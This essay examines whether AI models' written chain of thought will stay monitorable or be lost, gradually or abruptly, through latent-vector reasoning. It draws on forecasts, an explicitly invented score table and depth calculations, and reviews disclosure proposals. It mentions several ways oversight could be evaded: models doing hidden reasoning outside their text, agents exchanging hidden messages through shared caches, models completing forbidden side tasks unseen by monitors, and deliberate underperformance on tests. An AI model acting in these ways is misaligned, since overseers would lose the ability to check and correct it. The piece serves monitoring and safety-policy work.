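OpenAI's o3 would be a good model for testing this difference, because its use of words such as "watchers" changed during reinforcement learning. With a dictionary of features from before that training, OpenAI could check whether "watchers" now activates the features that "grader" used to activate. If it does, o3 acquired a new word for an old concept. If it instead activates a stable pattern that the old dictionary can't reconstruct, that pattern may represent a new concept, and researchers could change it to see how o3's behaviour responds.

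## Whether gradual progress can end in an abrupt break

The studies that looked for the same concepts before and after training mostly found slow change. People who expect an abrupt break are usually thinking instead of a company switching from models that reason in words to one that reasons in vectors. They argue that this could happen between one release and the next, even while capability keeps rising in small steps.

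### Smooth scores and a sudden switch

The argument starts from the claim that capability and legibility depend on different things. Capability tends to rise smoothly because it comes from data, computing power and many small improvements to training. Legibility depends largely on the medium a model reasons in, which developers choose mainly for performance and cost. If reasoning in vectors starts out worse than reasoning in words but improves faster, it will eventually become better, and developers will then switch to it.

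The scores below are invented, but they show what would follow.

| Model generation | Score when reasoning in words | Score when reasoning in vectors | What the company releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 45 | words, 60 |
| 2 | 65 | 56 | words, 65 |
| 3 | 70 | 67 | words, 70 |
| 4 | 75 | 78 | vectors, 78 |
| 5 | 80 | 89 | vectors, 89 |

Up to the fourth generation, the company's scores rise by 5, 5 and 8 points. Someone following the benchmark would notice a slightly better year than usual, but the text that monitors read in the third generation would be gone. The company switches methods when the two are about equally good, so there is no reason to expect a big jump in ability then. Smooth progress is therefore not evidence that the reasoning will stay legible.

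An abrupt break seems compatible with smooth progress, but that doesn't make one likely. For a break to be likely, reasoning in vectors would have to improve faster than reasoning in words at the scale of the leading models, which nobody has shown publicly. The tools for reading hidden states would also have to fail on the new model. DiffusionGemma passes vectors between its steps, yet it was about as easy to monitor as the ordinary model it came from.

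### What could set off a switch

Developers normally choose a model's architecture before pretraining, and every product built on that model uses that architecture. One decision can therefore change how all of a company's models reason. With the full-bandwidth transformer, a company could decide later, because the extra training passes come near the end of an otherwise ordinary run.

A company may be able to increase a looped model's hidden depth without a new training run, by raising the number of loops later. In the discussion below *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the essay's author expects that if large loop counts prove practical, someone is much more likely to build a looped model with a hidden depth of 10,000 operations than an ordinary model that deep. However, some small looped models became unreliable when run outside the range of loops used in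 training.

A switch could also follow from a change in how developers use their computing power. Rauno Arike, who also wrote the essay, made this point a year earlier in *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* (2025). Feeding hidden states back slows pretraining, but it has no similar disadvantage in reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate text one token at a time anyway. Companies once used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for everything after it, but xAI's announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply that the company had used equal amounts for both.

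If feedback triples the cost of pretraining and leaves other costs unchanged, the total nearly triples at the old ratio, when pretraining takes 100 times as much computation as later training. The total doubles when the two take equal amounts, and rises by only 18% when later training takes ten times as much as pretraining. The percentage increase shrinks gradually, but a company that will accept a 20% increase and not a 100% increase will change its decision at a single point between the two.

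A change may also look abrupt only to outsiders. If a company experiments with deeper designs for two years and tells nobody, the public will see the whole change on the day of release. UK AISI warns that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some of the loss could go unnoticed.

### The case for gradual loss

The invented scores leave out the designs that look most practical in 2026, which combine words and vectors. Looped and full-bandwidth transformers both write a token at every step. A company that uses them can gradually move reasoning out of the text, and the chain of thought may become shorter and less informative without disappearing.

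As looped models have grown, their loop counts have also fallen, from 32 in Huginn to four in Ouro and two in Loopie. Adding depth takes more time as well as more computation. According to Arike, companies rarely let a training run last more than six months because they want to use the latest hardware and methods. A deeper model takes longer to process each batch of data, so it gets through fewer batches in that time. Larger batches can make up for this only to a point.

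Words have an advantage over vectors because developers can train models on the reasoning in human writing, but have no comparable collection of reasoning in vectors. A useful model also has to write emails and programs, so it would constantly have to translate its concepts if they were far from language. Arike adopts the researcher James Chua's idea that natural language may be a local optimum, meaning that small departures from it make a model worse even if some distant alternative would be better.

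This is a good reason to expect written reasoning to last, but its end could still be abrupt. If every small step away from words makes a model worse, developers won't reach the better alternative gradually, and any who want it will have to switch all at once. Hybrids strengthen the case for gradual change because they may let developers move away from words in small steps that each improve the model.

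Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, even when their designs stay the same. The no-CoT time horizon has doubled about every 373 days. If Astra's horizon is 30 minutes, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated from mathematics problems, it would reach eight hours after four more doublings, or about four years at the historical rate. A model could then work without any written reasoning and still do half of the tasks that take a person a working day, even if no company had switched to reasoning in vectors.

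Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI tracked two imperfect proxies for monitorability: how capable models are without written reasoning, and how well they can control their chains of thought. Better pretraining and some architectural changes made models more capable without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase their control. Several such causes acting together over many releases would look more like a gradual decline in monitorability than an abrupt break.

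Reports from the three leading American companies also fit this picture. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collected what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October. All three described growing difficulty in monitoring their newest models. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than its predecessors, though it still judged the model's chain of thought legible and informative. After adjusting for length, the researchers found that chain of thought no more controllable than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, whereas Anthropic reported a slight increase in controllability for Claude Mythos 5.1.

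Gradual causes can produce a large change in a short time. In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". Six months later, it reported that monitorability had decreased substantially with Astra, a model that still reasons in text.

### What doubling the depth could do

The time horizon study allows a rough estimate of how much a single design change could matter. It found that among open models, 1.3 times as many layers went with a doubling of the no-CoT horizon. If a company multiplies the number of layers by r, then

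number of doublings = log r / log 1.3

For r = 2, this gives 0.693 / 0.262, or about 2.6 doublings, which multiplies the horizon by 6.2. GPT-5.5's horizon would rise from three minutes to roughly 19. At the trend rate of one doubling every 373 days, the change would add about 2.7 years of progress at once.

The starting figure is uncertain. Across the whole interval for GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives results from 5 minutes to more than 6 hours. The relation between layers and horizon is also uncertain because of the confounders in the experiments on open models.

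Looping the same layers should help less than adding new ones. A new layer has its own weights, so it can learn an operation that no other layer performs, or store facts that later steps need. A repeated layer reuses the same weights, which must then serve both early and late steps. Additional loops on the same token also presumably stop helping after some point.

Doubling a model's layers without changing their width roughly doubles its parameters, whereas the earlier estimate was that running a block twice is worth 1.38 times the parameters. If the horizon depended on parameters in the way the formula suggests, two loops would multiply it by 1.38^2.64, or about 2.3, raising it from three minutes to seven. That increase is equivalent to about 15 months of the trend. The person who gave the estimate expected the true value to be between 1.3 and 1.7, which would give a horizon of 6 to 12 minutes.

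Even this could be too low, because loops seem to help with reasoning more than with memory, and the horizon depends on both. It could also be too high if the relation for open models mostly reflects better training. A second loop might be equivalent to one to three years of ordinary progress.

A no-CoT horizon of 7 or 19 minutes is not a representational break. Even at 19 minutes, a model still has to write out its reasoning on tasks that take a person several hours, and its words keep their meanings. Larger increases are more worrying. By the same formula, extending the horizon 160 times, from three minutes to eight hours, takes about seven times as many layers. Nobody has tested the formula that far, and repeated layers would probably extend the horizon much less than it predicts. But it suggests that an adjustable loop count wouldn't need hundreds of settings to turn a slow loss into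 a sudden one. A company with a large looped model could find out whether ten or twenty would be enough by running the no-CoT tests at each setting.

### Forecasts and what has happened since

*AI 2027*, a scenario from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, describes models that pass vectors back to their first layer instead of a token. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* quotes the scenario's reason, the familiar comparison of one token with the thousands of numbers in a hidden state. That comparison overstates what models lose by using tokens. Davies and Bearman wrote in November 2026 that nobody had confirmed such an architecture in any frontier model. This lack of confirmation is weak evidence against the scenario, because companies keep their designs secret.

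Fabien Roger turned the general worry into a question with a definite test, in *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts and memories?* The question concerns the first publicly announced AI that speeds up AI progress 30 times, so that work which would take people with 2020-level AI 300 days takes ten. Such a system primarily uses text if it meets two conditions:

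- No chain of more than 100,000 serial operations avoids passing through words, or pieces of words, that make sense to at least some readers. The words don't have to be faithful.
- The system uses at least a million serial operations to produce an answer.

Roger counts only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications. Each layer has two for attention and two for the feedforward network. Circuit depth also includes every step of every addition, so a limit of 100,000 in Roger's units is far looser than a circuit depth of 100,000. For comparison, Roger notes that a brain whose neurons take a millisecond to fire could do 100,000 serial operations in 100 seconds.

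Arike considers this limit too generous and uses 10,000 operations instead. For a model as deep as GPT-3, that allows 25 passes between words rather than 250. Running all the layers four times per token would stay within both limits. Running them 64 times would take about 25,600 operations, which exceeds Arike's limit but not Roger's. A few hundred continuous thoughts in a row would exceed both. If OpenAI's statement about Astra's depth covers everything between readable words, Astra is well within both limits.

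Unlike Redwood's rule, Roger's test requires the words to make sense to someone. Reasoning that reinforcement learning had turned into gibberish would therefore fail the test, even though it consisted of ordinary tokens.

When Arike wrote in 2025, one prediction market put the chance of a yes to Roger's question at 47%. Another put the chance that transformers would still lead language modelling by 2026 at 91%. These odds are compatible because looped and full-bandwidth models are also transformers. Arike listed six arguments for a transition to neuralese and seven against, and reached no confident opinion, but was slightly more optimistic about transformers than the odds in either market implied.

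Some of those arguments are weaker now. In 2025, Arike pointed out that no method of feeding back hidden states had worked at scale. The full-bandwidth transformer has since avoided most of the training cost at 1 billion parameters, though that doesn't remove the objection for models hundreds of times larger. The argument that companies and customers value readable reasoning still holds, because both use it to find out why a model ignored an instruction, and companies also use it to build filters against misuse. Comparisons with people seem to help little, as Arike also concludes, since Einstein reported thinking in images but most people work on paper when a problem gets long.

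Experts interviewed for the UK AI Security Institute's report disagreed on whether latent reasoning will replace text. They also disagreed on whether monitoring a model's actions, with safeguards that block or undo suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. If it would, losing the text would matter less, because a monitor that relies only on actions doesn't need the text. The report identifies more than 20 ways that oversight could degrade and warns that they could compound.

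### Norms for choosing an architecture

Companies have publicly endorsed readable reasoning, though in terms that leave them room to abandon it. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to weigh monitorability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, went further in its January 2026 brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It advised developers, "all else equal", to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, until tools for reading hidden states offer similar insight. It also suggested that a company might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

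The brief adds that other considerations may override these recommendations. The invented scores suggest that the norm could still have some effect despite this loophole. All else is nearly equal when vectors first overtake words, so a company following the norm would stay with words in the fourth generation and give up 3 points. In the fifth generation, staying with words would mean giving up 9. If the company switched then, its score would jump from 75 to 89. The norm would have delayed the break and made it visible in the benchmark results.

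OpenAI has mostly committed to working on monitorability. It calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, its structured arguments that a system is safe. In April 2026 it released many of its monitorability tests for others to use (Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki has called strengthening chain-of-thought monitoring a core goal of the company's research. None of these statements sets a maximum depth or specifies what loss of monitorability would stop a release. One of the company's job advertisements, quoted in Arike's 2026 essay, mentions preparing for "potential losses of Chain-of-Thought monitorability".

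Companies can also reward a model's reasoning by accident. OpenAI did this with some models, investigated, and concluded that it had probably had little effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's evidence from the outside and found that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. That is a fairly good result for a voluntary review, and it shows that outsiders can usefully check a company's claim about monitorability when the company gives them evidence.

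### Reports that could give a warning

In his 2025 talk, Korbak called a move to latent architectures probably the most worrying threat to monitoring. He thought most policies in this area involve difficult trade-offs, but saw no significant downside to measuring monitorability and using the results in decisions. How much warning the measurements give depends on when companies make them and who sees them.

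Redwood Research's September proposal would have companies report on models before release. It covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes that only employees use. A company that had built a promising deep model would therefore have to disclose its depth while it could still easily abandon the design. Outsiders could check the disclosure without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false figures.

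Measuring only depth could miss some changes. AI agents that shared parts of their KV caches could exchange hidden messages with only a small increase in depth, so Redwood also wants to know how agents communicate. It suggests comparing a new design's effect on a model's scores without written reasoning to its effect on the model's overall scores. If the scores without written reasoning rise much more than their past relation to overall scores would predict, the design has probably helped the model move reasoning out of its text. This comparison would detect a sudden change even if overall scores rose smoothly.

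Redwood also sketches a stress test in which testers give a model an ordinary task and a forbidden side task, then see whether it can complete the side task without a monitor catching it. They start with a simple prompt, then improve it, and finally train the model to avoid detection. The training guards against a model that deliberately does badly on the test. Companies would share unredacted results with outside experts about every six months and publish a policy that defines which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would make one acceptable, and roughly how much of their research goes into such designs.

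Davies and Bearman ask for five kinds of evidence:

- access for qualified outsiders to raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture
- a score for how easily people can follow the reasoning
- tests of whether the reasoning is faithful
- the share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor
- how much the monitor gains from reading the reasoning instead of watching only actions

They selected these five from 21 candidates after scoring each for usefulness and practicality. Each of the three companies had published some of the five, but none had published all. The November version of their proposal added the architecture details. Without those details, someone with access to the reasoning could tell if a model had stopped writing, but not if it wrote as usual and did more of its thinking outside the text.

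The companies have responded cautiously on access. Google DeepMind has said it may let evaluators see raw chains of thought when this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Anthropic would "generally seek" to share architectural information that is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns of a high risk of leaks. METR, the evaluation organisation, has received raw reasoning from several developers for a pilot assessment, so sharing is possible under agreed terms.

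Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI has, must send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time a model reaches the market, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). The report covers evaluations, safeguards and the findings of external evaluators, and includes five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. TNW points out that inputs and outputs are what remains when the reasoning is no longer written as text. The samples might therefore reveal little about a switch to reasoning in vectors, and a duty to report would not oblige companies to keep reasoning readable.

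draganover makes a cheaper request. OpenAI has published how its base models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, and draganover wants every leading company to do the same. With those figures, outsiders could tell whether a new model's hidden ability had grown about as much as its pretraining would predict. An unexplained jump would be a reason to ask about its architecture.

### Cost, secrecy and competition

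All of these proposals assume that companies will accept some loss of performance to keep reasoning readable. Arike doubts that they would do so for long if neuralese models turned out to be much more capable. A commenter on the 2025 essay expects every AI company, including those that emphasise safety, to adopt such a breakthrough once it has dealt with the immediate problems in the models' behaviour. Companies already give up some computing power for oversight, and TNW puts the overhead of OpenAI's monitoring of its own systems at 20%. But nobody outside the companies knows how much performance they would give up at frontier scale by refusing latent reasoning.

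Researchers could train models to write reasoning that is more useful to monitors. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output. It uses mutual information, which measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about that output. Calculating this doesn't require a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways, including through compression. It could help against drift, but it works on text, so it would be of little use if the reasoning had moved into vectors. It also trains the chain of thought directly, which companies have tried to avoid.

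Kahn reports that hiding part of a model's reasoning makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on its outputs. This could give companies a further incentive to adopt less readable reasoning, even if their models were no more capable. The Frontier Model Forum brief does not recommend that companies publish raw reasoning, because doing so could bring outside pressure to clean it up. Both concerns are reasons to show the reasoning and the architecture only to a few trusted evaluators, as Davies and Bearman propose, though the public would then depend on the evaluators' judgement.

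Competition makes it hard for any one company to hold back. Davies and Bearman expect shared disclosure to help, since a company may accept the drawbacks of readable reasoning if it can see that its competitors do too. But disclosure could also reveal that a competitor had gained a lot from a deeper model, and so encourage others to copy it. OpenAI released Astra despite its lower monitorability, and faced public criticism and questions from a US senator after reporting it. Davies and Bearman conclude that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough.

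Kokotajlo has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with precise technical specifications. Governments could also require readable reasoning in advanced models, or buy only models that have it. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), O'Keefe and Winter argue on legal grounds that gains in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. A rule in one country might push development abroad, which is a reason to seek an international agreement. Pachocki has called for international coordination on AI safety more generally.

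However, a standard or agreement would have to last. While it held, small experiments would continue and the advantage of latent reasoning might grow. If it then collapsed, several companies could put large amounts of computing power into the forbidden designs at the same time, and capability might jump just as the readable reasoning disappeared. A temporary agreement could therefore lead to a worse break than having no agreement, unless researchers used the delay to develop tools that can read the new models.
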